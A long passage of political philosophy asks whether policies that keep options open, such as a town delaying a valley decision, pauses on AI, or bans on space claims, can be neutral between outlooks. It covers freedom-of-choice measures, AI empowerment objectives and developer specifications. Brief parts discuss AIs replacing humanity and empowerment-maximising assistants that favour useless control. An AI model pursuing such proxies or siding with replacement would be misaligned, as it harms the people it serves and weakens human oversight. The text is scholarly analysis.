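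Distrust of the people who will decide later is not always a reason to act now. The people in charge today may be just as bad, and an irreversible step can lock in their mistakes. Whether someone who worries about option disvalue should accept a delay depends largely on whether she trusts present or future decision-makers more, and people of almost any outlook could answer either way.

### Commitment

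Some people accept the first three premises and still see no reason to wait. Imagine a religious community that wants to consecrate the valley and vow never to alter it. Its members value the vow because they cannot take it back, so if the council offers them a covenant they can renew each year, it is offering something different. They could make their vow after the study ends, but the elders who wanted to make it might be dead by then.

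Rudisill discusses a more extreme case, the view John Stuart Mill called the "Calvinistic theory". It holds that self-will is the great human offence, that people can do good only by obeying, and that the only capacity they need is the capacity to surrender to God's will. A believer in this theory has no use for a period in which everyone considers what they want, because more options would only give people more ways to disobey.

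Rudisill adds the assumption that the good requires general obedience, not just the believer's own. A government can let a monk take permanent vows, or let a woman give away her fortune, while forbidding anyone to make a permanent choice for the whole town. Many people who value commitment can accept that arrangement, but a believer who needs everyone to obey can't, because his neighbours' freedom to deliberate is itself incompatible with the society he wants.

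A cautious assistant should therefore treat commitments differently depending on whom they bind. If its developer wrote the rule about keeping options open so broadly that the assistant wouldn't help a novice arrange her final vows, the rule would work against ways of life built on commitment. A narrower rule, covering only steps that bind people who haven't agreed to them, would give fewer people this reason to object.

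### Perry's objection

Iwasa takes a more general objection to the fifth premise, that the reason for waiting ranks no outlook above another, from a 1989 article by the legal scholar Michael Perry. Perry argued that whenever a government makes a contested choice, at least one conception of the good will imply that choice and another will imply a different one. Any justification of the choice must therefore side with one of them. Choosing to be neutral is also a contested choice, so, in Perry's words, "There is no neutral justification for neutral political justification." In his view, neutral politics is just one conception of politics, competing with theocratic and Stalinist ones.

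Iwasa applies this to political liberalism, the project in which Rawls and the philosopher Charles Larmore looked for political principles that people with different views could share. Larmore counted principles as neutral if people could justify them without appealing to their own controversial views of the good life. Iwasa replies that adopting such principles already favours people whose main beliefs are those principles. He concludes that people should stop asking how to be neutral and instead discuss which good to seek.

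Perry reaches this conclusion too quickly, because a justification can support a choice that an outlook condemns without relying on the claim that the outlook is mistaken or inferior. Suppose the council postpones construction because the only bridge into the valley has collapsed. The reservoir's keenest supporters think nothing should delay the work, so the council has decided against them. But its reason is the collapsed bridge, and it has made no judgment about the worth of reservoirs. The postponement therefore passes Patten's test of neutral justification.

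The objection is stronger when applied to the justification for the council's reason. If the council is asked why it should wait for people to reflect, it has to say something like "a decision people reach by reflection is better, or more legitimate, than one somebody makes for them". A theocrat rejects this, and so does a Stalinist who thinks the party already understands history. The council can't make the claim acceptable to them by rewording it.

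As Patten notes, Thomas Nagel raised a similar doubt about Rawls's veil of ignorance in 1973. Nagel thought the device presupposed an individualistic idea of the good, on which the best thing for a person is to follow his own path unimpeded as long as he respects other people's rights. The same doubt applies if a government judges a pause by asking what someone would want if she did not know her own outlook. She would probably want time and resources, but partly because the test treats her as someone who will later choose her own path. The Calvinist would say that the test leaves out her duty to obey, which is the most important fact about her.

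### Neutral conduct for reasons that are not neutral

Patten accepts that his case for neutrality rests on a value that is not neutral, but he does not think this weakens the case. He distinguishes an "upstream" account, in which neutrality is a master principle that limits every other justification, from a "downstream" account, in which neutrality follows from other values. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which is already neutral. The drafters of a constitution might protect speech regardless of its content because they agree with Mill that free speech reveals the truth. In both cases, the reason for the neutral conduct is partisan in some deeper sense. Patten calls Waldron's discussion of this point valuable.

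This answers the charge of incoherence, since a referee can be neutral between the teams without being neutral about whether football is worth playing. It also means no longer claiming that a policy of waiting is neutral about everything. Anyone who defends waiting this way has to say which value it serves, and different values support different policies.

Mill appealed to happiness, which he thought consisted in living autonomously. He wanted the state to be neutral between the many ways of living that realise this good, but saw no need for it to be neutral about the good itself. Rawls hoped to avoid relying on anything so contested, so he appealed to political values that people with very different aims could all accept as limits on how they pursue those aims. Rudisill argues that the difference is smaller than it looks, because the Calvinist does not accept Rawls's political values either.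 The Calvinist doesn't regard the disagreement around him as reasonable, or as something a state should accommodate.

Patten himself grounds neutrality in fair opportunity for self-determination. He defines self-determination as being able to pursue and fulfil the conception of the good that one actually holds. The state therefore owes no neutrality to conceptions hostile to other people's self-determination. Someone who demanded neutrality for such a view would be asking the state to respect his fair opportunity by denying it to others. Even for other conceptions, weightier considerations can override the state's reason to be neutral.

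This value gives only limited support for waiting. Option preservation protects what people may want after reflection, whereas Patten is concerned with what they want now. A year of study obstructs the resident who already has a settled wish for a reservoir and an interest in pursuing it. Patten's value supports a delay mainly when one group's irreversible step would take away other people's opportunity to pursue their own aims, as permanent ownership of most of the solar system might. It gives no general reason to postpone decisions until everyone has thought more about philosophy.

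A pause justified by peace should last only as long as there is a danger of conflict, while one justified by autonomous reflection might need to last for generations. A government that refuses to say which value it is relying on can't explain when its pause should end.

### Shared and converging reasons

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus offered a way to justify a policy without finding one reason that everyone accepts. Writers on public justification call it consensus when everyone supports a law for the same reason, and convergence when they support it for different reasons. As Liberal Currents explains it, neutrality in Gaus's sense requires only that a law be mutually justifiable. A ban on pork would be neutral between Jews and Muslims because each group could accept it on the basis of its own faith.

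The reasons can be far from liberal. Catholic integralists want Catholicism to be the state religion, but they accept religious liberty for unbaptised people because they think God, and no worldly authority, has jurisdiction over religion.

The five-premise argument is meant to secure consensus by giving everyone the same reason to wait. A defender could instead seek convergence, where people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, a government that has no rockets might support a ban on permanent claims in space because it fears losing the race. Believers who think the heavens belong to God could support the ban too, and so could a socialist who fears a private monopoly. None of them has to be uncertain about values or think that choice is good. The diplomat who drafts the treaty doesn't have to endorse any of their reasons, because she can justify the ban on the grounds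 that each of them has a reason to accept it.

But the convergence includes only the people who support the policy. The pork ban is not neutral towards pig farmers or people who eat pork. Convergence can also be temporary, since the government without rockets may drop the ban on mining the Moon once it acquires some. And people who support a policy for different reasons may want different versions of it. A believer who thinks that mining the Moon is sacrilege would not allow the temporary expeditions that the socialist would permit.

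Someone must also decide whose agreement counts. Rawls limited this to reasonable people. An essay in Liberal Currents criticises that standard because it always seems to admit a narrow band of liberals, and prefers Gaus's test of whether people are to blame for their beliefs. By this test, it makes little sense to blame the Amish for driving unlit buggies on busy roads, because they lack access to the reasons that would make them guilty, but Nazis can be blamed because they know better, or should. In the valley, Gaus's test would give weight to the objections of a sincere believer in obedience, whom Rawls's limit would probably exclude. It would also require the council to judge which residents ought to know better, and a resident it blamed is unlikely to think the process neutral.

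Liberal Currents doesn't claim that its defence of neutrality is free of values. It bases neutrality on the moral worth of relationships in which people take each other's perspectives seriously. So although convergence widens the range of people who can accept a policy, the reason for seeking their acceptance is still a moral one that some of them may reject.

### The reasons that developers give

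Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their AI models to behave. Both companies argue for caution more on the grounds that a model might be wrong than on the grounds that humanity has not yet chosen its values.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. Anthropic writes that humanity need not get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, "but we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". Because training is still far from perfect, any version of its model Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, so Anthropic wants humans to be able to find and correct such faults before they spread. It asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning,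 and limits this priority to the current period of AI development.

This reason does not favour reservoirs, houses or an empty valley. A fault in the assistant could hurt any of the groups, so even a resident who is sure of her own view has a reason to want an assistant that people can correct. But the reason is not entirely neutral. Anthropic needs some standard of what makes values harmful, and its argument that a good person in Claude's position would respect this minimal form of oversight is an ethical claim. Anyone who accepts the reason also sides with human correction against people who think that AIs will soon make better decisions than humans do.

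Some utilitarians argue that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end civilisation, but AIs that replaced humanity might build one of their own. In their view, anyone who calls the replacement a comparable loss must either show that AI lives would be worth less or prefer human control for its own sake. Their opponents answer that the equal worth of an AI civilisation is a strong claim that also needs evidence. People who adopt a policy of keeping options open for humans take a position in this dispute, at least provisionally.

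In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle to its Model Spec that the assistant should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible approaches, according to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In the October version, OpenAI (2025) connected this caution with two kinds of failure. First, the assistant might misjudge what the user wants, or follow malicious instructions that a third party has hidden in a website, so it should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent. Second, it might understand a task but carry it out badly, in which case controlling side effects would limit the damage.

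On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is harm minimisation, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company does not claim its models fully live up to the new Spec yet.

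The update also made the principle on side effects easier to override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi notes that OpenAI moved the principle from the root level, which no user can change, to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. He regrets the move, though he mentions an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the change made no functional difference given what users could already do.

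OpenAI's concern with misread instructions and bungled tasks is about as neutral as a reason can be, since people of every outlook want an assistant to carry out the order they meant. But it justifies only checking the order with the user, not waiting after the user has confirmed it. If an official clearly tells the assistant to open the sluices and overrides its caution about side effects, the assistant no longer has reason to fear misunderstanding him, even though the town is still divided. The principle protects the official's intentions, so it protects the town's options only if another rule requires the assistant to find out whether he has the authority to decide.

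Human agency is a reason that could extend to the rest of the town, but it is less neutral. Mill would have welcomed it, but the Calvinist he describes would see it as an instruction to encourage self-will. Harm minimisation can't settle the matter alone, because the residents disagree about whether a flooded valley or an unprotected village is the greater harm. OpenAI openly lists agency among its values, so it is in the position Patten describes, asking for some even-handedness on grounds that are not themselves neutral.

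### Where the argument holds

A government can justify waiting without ranking outlooks, but only to people who meet certain conditions. They must be unsure what they would endorse, or fear conflict or a rival's irreversible step enough to prefer a delay. They must also be able to bear the losses from the delay, and not expect later choosers to do something much worse than people would do today. Any permanent commitments they value must bind only the people who make them. Many religious and secular outlooks are compatible with these conditions. The conditions exclude people who think everyone must obey the truth now, and often those who see a grave wrong that only an irreversible step would end.

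Within that range, the reason for waiting passes Patten's test of justification. But the decision to seek agreement within that range depends on another value, such as peace or fair opportunity, which the government should name.

The cautious assistant has the broadest support when its developer appeals to the risk of machine error, because people who are certain of their values have as much reason to fear that error as anyone else. A developer who wants the assistant to keep waiting after its instructions are clear has to rely on the narrower argument about undecided values. The case for a timed pause depends more on the pause's length and on disputed forecasts. Its defenders can offer the impatient an end date, but people who expect early cures and little danger may have no reason of their own to accept the pause. More governments might support a ban on permanent claims in space because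 their interests converge, at least while most of them expect to lose a race for territory. But the ban has no fixed end, so both those who want to settle space and those who want to close it for ever would have to accept waiting for a decision that may not come in their lifetimes.

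## Whether options can be counted without ranking them

Suppose the town's council has agreed to wait, for reasons that don't depend on ranking residents' outlooks, but the valley's slopes are slipping and must be stabilised. One contractor proposes drains that would rule out a reservoir while they were in place, and another proposes embankments that would leave too little flat ground for houses. The council can't choose between these bids just by aiming to keep options open. It also needs a rule for what counts as an option and how much each option matters, and that rule can favour reservoirs or houses even if the people who wrote it had no preference.

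Counting is the obvious candidate, because it gives every option the same weight whatever anyone thinks of it.

### The counting theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three mild-looking axioms imply that sets must be ranked by the number of options they contain. A ≽ B means that choosing from set A gives a person at least as much freedom of choice as choosing from set B, A ≻ B means that it gives more, and A ~ B means that it gives the same. The relation is transitive, so if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

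- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* For any options x and y, {x} ~ {y}. A person with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- *Strict monotonicity.* If x and y are different, {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
- *Independence.* If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change their order.

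The only ranking of finite sets that satisfies all three is the one on which A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many members as B.

The proof starts with the no-choice axiom, which makes {reservoir} and {houses} equal in rank. Independence keeps them equal when a meadow is added to both, so {reservoir, meadow} ranks equally with {houses, meadow}. Swapping one option at a time can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size rank equally. Monotonicity ranks {reservoir, houses} above {reservoir}, and adding the same options to both preserves that ranking. An extra option therefore always improves a set, and a larger set ranks above a smaller one even if they have no options in common.

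Pattanaik and Xu called this counting rule naive. In their counterexample, a traveller who can take a blue car or a train seems freer than one who can take a blue car or a red car, yet each has two options.

The same thing could happen in the valley. Suppose a northern access road would let the town choose between houses, a meadow and a reservoir with a 40-metre dam. A southern road would allow only a reservoir, but the dam could be 40, 41, 42 or 43 metres high. The southern road wins the count by four options to three, although it rules out both houses and a meadow. If an engineer lists the heights to the nearest centimetre, the southern road has 301 options. The builders could add options to the northern road in the same way by listing different colours of front door. Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide which road wins, and the theorem provides no rule for drawing it up.

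### Weights and ranges

*Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert 1993) showed that the equal weights come from the no-choice axiom. Ranking sets by the total weight of their options satisfies monotonicity and independence even if the weights are unequal, as long as they are all positive. Klemisch-Ahlert thought unequal weights were sometimes right, because a life with enough food and basic liberties should not count the same as one of starvation and severe restrictions, even for a person who has only one of them available.

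The council can deal with the dams by weighting the options. If each dam height gets a quarter of a point and houses and a meadow get one point each, the northern road scores 2.25 and the southern road 1. But these weights require someone to decide that four dams are worth as much as one meadow.

Klemisch-Ahlert also showed that a comparison between two sets of options holds under every set of positive weights only when one set contains the other. A plan that leaves the reservoir, houses and meadow possible beats a plan that leaves only the houses and meadow, whatever positive weight the reservoir gets. If each plan keeps an option that the other loses, some weights favour the first plan and others the second. Most status-quo policies are in this position. A timed pause, for example, keeps open a slower path to advanced AI but closes the option of having certain cures this decade.

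The council could measure the range of its options instead of their number. Klemisch-Ahlert represents options as points in a space and says that a new one adds freedom only if it lies outside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. The council could plot each plan for the valley by the percentage of land under water and the percentage under houses. An empty valley is (0, 0), a full reservoir is (100, 0) and a full housing estate is (0, 100). Every mixed plan lies within that triangle, so on this measure a half-and-half compromise adds no freedom, even if it is the plan most residents could accept.

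*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes another approach, which Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. They added a measure of how similar options are, defined without reference to anyone's preferences. But people with different values also disagree about which options are similar. A planner may see consecrating a valley and making it a nature reserve as nearly the same option, since nothing is built there in either case, while the believers who want to consecrate it would find that absurd.

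### What makes an option worth having

Amartya Sen objected to counting options because he thought those nobody has reason to value add little to freedom. If the council learns that the valley could also hold a toxic waste dump, its list grows by one, but the residents are hardly freer. Sen considered it absurd to judge how free we are without considering our preferences among the things we can choose.

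In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor made a related argument against defining freedom purely as the absence of interference. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. Londoners stop at lights every day and only a minority of them worship in public, so Albania could be the freer country by a count of obstructed acts. Taylor rejected the count because stopping at a light hardly matters, whereas worship is central to many people's lives.

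Ranking religion above driving is less partisan than ranking one religion above another. An atheist who campaigns against the churches can agree that religion matters more than driving. Garnett gives a similar example in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, where two people can agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is wider than a choice between two packets of contraceptives, and still disagree radically about abortion. But weighting whole areas of life also helps some outlooks more than others. If an assistant protects worship strongly and land use weakly, a congregation keeps its chapel, while people who hold a wild valley sacred may lose the valley.

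Garnett lists several answers to the question of whose values should set the weights. Sen uses the preferences of the person whose freedom is at issue, and Kenneth Arrow uses preferences she might come to have. Martha Nussbaum uses values that people with different reasonable doctrines could all endorse. Taylor holds that some purposes really are more important than others.

Arrow's answer suits a status-quo policy best, because one reason to wait is that people may change their minds. But applying it requires someone to estimate which changes are likely, and an outlook with few followers today will probably get a low weight. If the council instead gives every conceivable preference the same weight, it is again only counting options.

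### Carter's defence of freedom as such

The philosopher Ian Carter thinks that freedom has a value that doesn't depend on which options it contains. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) he calls this non-specific value, and separates it from the specific value of a particular liberty, such as the liberty to practise a religion. One reason he gives for non-specific value is that people make mistakes about what is valuable, so options that look worthless today may turn out to matter. Another is that everyone can learn from other people's experiments. People give similar reasons for preserving options while humanity deliberates.

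Carter measures how much freedom someone has by the extent of the physical changes she is able to make to the world. He hoped this would also deal with near-duplicates, so that the freedom to buy a second brand of washing powder would add much less than the freedom to buy washing powder at all, because she could already wash her clothes. Matthew Kramer pointed out that Carter's formula counts combinations of actions, so it counts washing clothes once for each brand, and Carter conceded that the formula was probably at fault. Garnett adds a problem that a better formula would not fix. A list of fifty different wines offers more variety than a list of fifty merlots, but drinking from either list changes the physical world about as much.

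The physical measure has a larger problem when people disagree about the future. On this measure, the freedom to take an asteroid apart would count for vastly more than the freedom to spend a life in prayer. Carter can reply that he measures only the amount of freedom, and that prayer may have greater specific value. But a policy that tried to preserve the largest amount of freedom would still serve people who want to settle space much better than contemplatives.

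Robert Sugden asked in 2003 why physics should have this privilege, when a biologist or an artist would measure change differently. He concluded that "measures of opportunity are biased against individuality and originality", because any measure rests on assumptions about what people might normally want to choose. Carter answered that Sugden was confusing a measure with the reasons for adopting it. Those reasons can depend on values, such as Mill's belief in autonomy and progress, but the measure itself does not imply that any one ethical view is superior. Garnett thinks Carter is broadly right. If we know why we value opportunity, we can argue about which measure suits that reason.

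Carter's distinction parallels Patten's claim that neutral conduct can rest on a value that is not neutral, but it doesn't make the asteroid and the prayer count equally. Garnett's own solution is to assess liberty by quantity, variety and specific value together, with weights that depend on how strong the reasons for neutrality are. He expects philosophical debate to settle those weights, but a council that has postponed its decision until the debate is over needs them now.

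Even an imperfect measure can do some good. Garnett imagines a dictator who used to permit only the activities he valued and now permits a wide range of others. The range is wide by the dictator's own standards, but his subjects are still almost certainly better off from the standpoint of liberal neutrality.

### Empowerment

Engineers have to choose such a measure when they want an AI to protect people's options. A common choice is empowerment, which scores how far a person's actions can influence later states of the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, described it for an abstract organism as a measure of the options "available and visible" to it. Formally, the empowerment of a person in state *s* is

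E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is a sequence of *n* actions, S′ is the state *n* steps later, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the resulting state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into two terms:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The person scores highly if she could end up in many different states and each action has a predictable result.

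If four actions are certain to lead to four different states, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four have the same observed result, it is log₂ 1 = 0, as *Active Inference* (2026) shows in a small example. Whenever results are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results that the system can tell apart. It therefore ranks situations as Pattanaik and Xu's rule would if it counted distinguishable results instead of options.

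The choice of states reintroduces the near-duplicates. Suppose an assistant records four possible heights of dam for the valley, but only one entry for houses and one for a meadow. The town then has six possible results and an empowerment of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Ruling out the reservoir leaves two results and lowers empowerment by 1.58 bits. Ruling out houses leaves five and lowers it by 0.26. An assistant that protects empowerment will resist losing the reservoir about six times as strongly as losing the houses, because somebody described dams in more detail.

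The list of actions adds a second weighting. If the list leaves out petitions, the assistant can allow the council to abolish them without lowering anyone's score. Actions that don't change the recorded state, such as a private vow, add nothing to the score.

The count also depends on the time horizon. If the assistant looks one year ahead and records only whether a slope is wooded, it will record the same bare hillside whichever trees foresters plant, even though they may care a great deal about the choice. If it looks 200 years ahead, it may overlook a house that stands for 80 years and then falls down.

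People can also have influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer an interface with broad but useless control to one that lets a person attain every goal she might have. In the valley, a panel that selects one of three land uses gives the town 1.58 bits of empowerment, while a panel that sets the street lamps to one of 1,000 shades gives 9.97 bits, so the assistant would install the lamp panel.

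### Counting goals instead

One remedy is to score goals instead of states. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's capability C for a goal as the discounted probability that she would attain it if she pursued it. Her power is then

log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have. They require ζ to be greater than 1 and suggest 2. If she can attain any one of *k* goals for certain, and none of the others, her power is log₂ *k*. The AI does not have to guess which goal she actually holds.

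Heitzig and Potham include a neutrality axiom, under which the score depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on what they are. This stops the AI from singling out a particular goal, but the formula still gives more weight to goals that are likely to succeed and can be reached soon. With ζ at 2, a goal with a 90 per cent chance of success contributes 0.81 to the sum, and one with a 10 per cent chance contributes 0.01. The second goal is a ninth as likely to succeed but gets an eighty-first of the weight. If the discount is 1 per cent a year, a goal that is certain to succeed in a century contributes only about 0.13. People who want a modest, reliable life soon will therefore count for more than people who hope to found a colony on another planet.

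The choice of goals also matters, because someone can still split "a reservoir" into four goals by height. Heitzig and Potham propose drawing the goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general. This avoids collecting data about individuals but may represent common goals better than rare ones. They also outline a version without a separately chosen set of goals, but somebody still has to decide how finely to divide the states in the AI's model of the world.

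### An assistant trained to empower

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a simplified form of empowerment to train coding assistants. They cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. Each assistant learned to write the longest stretch that was predictable enough and then stop, so that the programmer could make the next real decision. They reasoned that a person has little influence over the outcome when she types what anyone would have typed.

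Eighteen programmers compared one of these assistants with an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. They said they preferred the trained one in 78 per cent of cases. They accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study covered two short programming problems, so it is modest evidence that people like an assistant that stops at decision points, and it did not test whether they want one that keeps open choices about how to live.

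The method also relies on a language model's sense of what is usual to identify which decisions are real. Sugden's worry about originality applies to a programmer who works in an unusual way, because the assistant may treat a step she meant to do differently as obvious and fill it in for her.

Ellis and colleagues use *effective* empowerment, which measures the influence a person has if she behaves as expected. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) contrasts it with *potential* empowerment, the influence she would have if she made the best use of her situation. If the town never considers leaving the valley empty, losing that option does not reduce its effective empowerment. An assistant meant to protect what people might want after reflection would do better to use potential empowerment, even though it depends on how somebody described the states. Either score, applied to one person, also leaves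 out the losses of anybody whose influence shrinks as hers grows.

### A list of general-purpose means

A council could stop measuring options and instead protect the means people need for almost any plan: time, resources, information and the power to revise a decision. Rawls proposed something similar with his primary goods, such as rights, income and the social bases of self-respect, which he thought citizens would want whatever their idea of a good life.

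Sen objected that primary goods are only means to ends, and that freedom depends on what a person can achieve with them. If the council broadcasts its debate on the radio, a deaf resident and a hearing one receive the same broadcast, but only the hearing one can use it. But Klemisch-Ahlert notes that achievements like self-respect are very hard to measure, and Heitzig and Potham add that compiling a list of fundamental capabilities is also difficult.

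The items on the council's list are also worth different amounts to people with different outlooks. Money does more for people with expensive projects. Time is worth little to villagers who may drown next spring, and the power to revise has no value for a community that wants to make a vow it can't take back. Treating every item alike does not avoid the problem. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) notes that a rule under which swapping the items makes no difference may be too restrictive when people attach different importance to them.

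Adding the items up requires weights again. Suppose one policy leaves the town ten years and 80 million for its eventual project, and another leaves five years and 100 million. The first policy is better only if a year is worth more than 4 million. Patient and impatient residents will disagree about that, and the council can't settle it by calling both time and money general-purpose.

The list is workable if the council uses it only as a set of minimums. The council can require any interim policy to leave every resident a certain amount of time, money and information, and some way to reopen the decision. It then doesn't have to weigh the items against each other or say which final plan is best, though it does have to decide how high each minimum should be. People with many different outlooks can accept such minimums, including some who disagree sharply about the valley. The list is less neutral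 towards people who reject one of its items altogether.

It can also help the council choose between the two contractors. If both bids meet the minimums, but removing the drains later would cost 2 million and removing the embankments 20 million, the council can choose the drains because they are easier to undo. The builders and the reservoir party could both accept that reason. But if the drains would cut through an old burial ground, no payment will undo the harm to families with relatives buried there, and the council will overlook their loss unless somebody puts burial grounds on the list.

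## How an even-handed aim produces uneven effects

The families with relatives in the burial ground lose out under a rule that nobody designed to harm them. Status-quo policies can produce unequal results like this in at least five ways. In terms of Raz's two chances, a policy can make it harder for people to live by an outlook they already hold, or it can change how many people adopt it. Most of the evidence is arguments and mathematical models, and the most directly relevant experiments use simulated assistants on a small grid.

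### Projects that lose value with delay

A timed pause costs more to a patient who hopes that AI will cure her than to someone whose plans for the galaxy would take a million years anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this cost for people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would bring medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it gives people more expected years than never launching when

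(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how good the medicine is. If average remaining life rose only to 60 years, it would fall to a third.

Bostrom also models pausing before a launch rather than never launching, with safety research lowering the risk over time. In many of the cases he models, the best plan is to develop a capable system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

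Waiting harms some people much more than others. Suppose a pause delays the cures by ten years. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year has a 35 per cent chance of living to see them, while a healthy 20-year-old's chance is over 99 per cent. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are secure in the status quo. In his models, people who care less about the distant future should want a later launch if life afterwards would only be longer, but an earlier one if it would also be much better.

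These differences in circumstances also affect people's outlooks. A long pause looks harmful to someone who counts only people who already exist, or who gives priority to the worst off. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best for someone who also counts everyone who might ever live, if the delays make extinction less likely. Some other values also favour delay. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want to live in a world they understand and want their children to have happy lives. The response was that concern for one's children does favour a later date, but concern for one's parents favours an earlier one.

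According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Many of today's elderly would die before then. The plan would also change who has influence by spreading power across more companies and countries.

A person's age doesn't determine whether they would lose from a delay in AI. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he expects a delay to lengthen his life. People will certainly die during a pause, but we can only predict whether AI would have saved them.

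### Outlooks that institutions already serve

A cautious assistant still does reversible work while the people it works for deliberate, and much of that work keeps existing arrangements running. Suppose a town collects 50,000 a year for the upkeep of its historic church. The assistant keeps collecting it because the town could stop an annual levy at any time. After ten years, the congregation has received 500,000 and the town's humanists have received none of it. Although each payment could have been reversed, nobody will ask for the money back.

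The levy makes it easier for churchgoers to live by their faith. It may also bring them new members, since a sound roof and a paid choir make a church more attractive. The humanists can argue for abolition throughout the ten years, and the council may not want to hold them back. But the humanists still start each year's campaign a little further behind. This is an argument about how institutions work, and the size of the effect will vary from case to case. Some institutions lose support the longer people live under them.

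A developer could try to counteract the advantage by having the AI protect weaker parties. Heitzig and Potham do this in their proposal for an AI that preserves human power. They combine everyone's power with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is a person's power in bits and a larger ξ gives more priority to the weak. Take two residents with 4 bits and 2 bits. If ξ is 1, P is about 1.68. If the AI moves one bit from the stronger resident to the weaker, each has 3 bits and P rises to 2, so the AI has a reason to make the transfer. There is also a limit on trade-offs. When both residents have 3 bits and one of them falls below 2, no gain to the other, however large, can make up for the loss.

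An AI with this objective would help people whom existing institutions neglect, at the expense of people who think they have earned their advantages. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to follow social norms and avoid irreversible changes, which would favour established outlooks. They offer proofs and stylised examples, but no experiment that shows which tendency would be stronger.

### Aims that need an irreversible act

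The AI researcher Evan Hubinger has written about whether an AI can be neutral between objectives. One of his readers suggested imagining a maze in which half the destinations lie behind a one-way door on the left and half behind a one-way door on the right. Any policy that sends the traveller through a door puts half the destinations out of reach, so it helps some aims at the expense of others. A status-quo policy keeps the traveller in the hallway, where both doors are still available, but this already gives anyone who only wanted to stay in the hallway what they want.

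If governments ban permanent claims in space for 20 years and renew the ban four times, someone who wants Mars left alone gets her wish for a century. She has no guarantee that the ban will continue, but she can live by her outlook in the meantime. A settler who wants to found a city that her descendants will own gets nothing during that century, although each renewal leaves her option formally open. A scientist who needs a research station for five years is hardly affected.

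Who loses also depends on which irreversible acts the ban covers. If it forbids ownership but allows temporary mining, a company could take ice from a lunar crater where no more will form for millions of years. The company would gain, and people who want the Moon untouched would suffer a permanent loss.

Because only some aims have temporary substitutes, this mechanism must exist, and no experiment is needed to show that it does. How many people hold aims without such substitutes is an open question.

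### Changes in how many people hold a view

Suppose 40 per cent of the town's residents want houses in the valley and the rest want a reservoir. Each year 2 per cent of the residents die or leave, whatever their views, and newcomers replace them. Of the newcomers, 60 per cent want houses. After *n* years, the share who want houses is

0.6 − 0.2 × 0.98ⁿ.

Support for the houses reaches 45 per cent after 14 years and passes half in the thirty-fifth. A council that ends its study after 14 years will therefore find a majority for the reservoir, and one that waits 35 years will find a majority for houses, even if no resident ever changes her mind. Until the vote, the reservoir's supporters can argue for it as freely as before, so the longer wait hurts them only by keeping it from being adopted.

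Christiano describes the same problem over a longer period. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future could do little to secure them. A noble who trusted later generations to be wiser needed only to stop his civilisation from doing anything rash, so delay suits him much better. Christiano is not very worried about this, partly because his own values exist only because earlier generations gave way to later ones. He worries more that people may be more easily persuaded of some values than others. A simple ideology such as maximising the complexity of the universe might spread faster than a subtle one, and people with subtle values could not copy its methods.

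People will keep using today's assistants during a pause in training new ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that assistants have meaningful potential to disempower their users. Users rated interactions higher when this potential was greater, so a firm that trains its assistant on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. The study concerns individual users' agency, so it does not show which outlooks gain followers.

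### The argument that aligned models lean left

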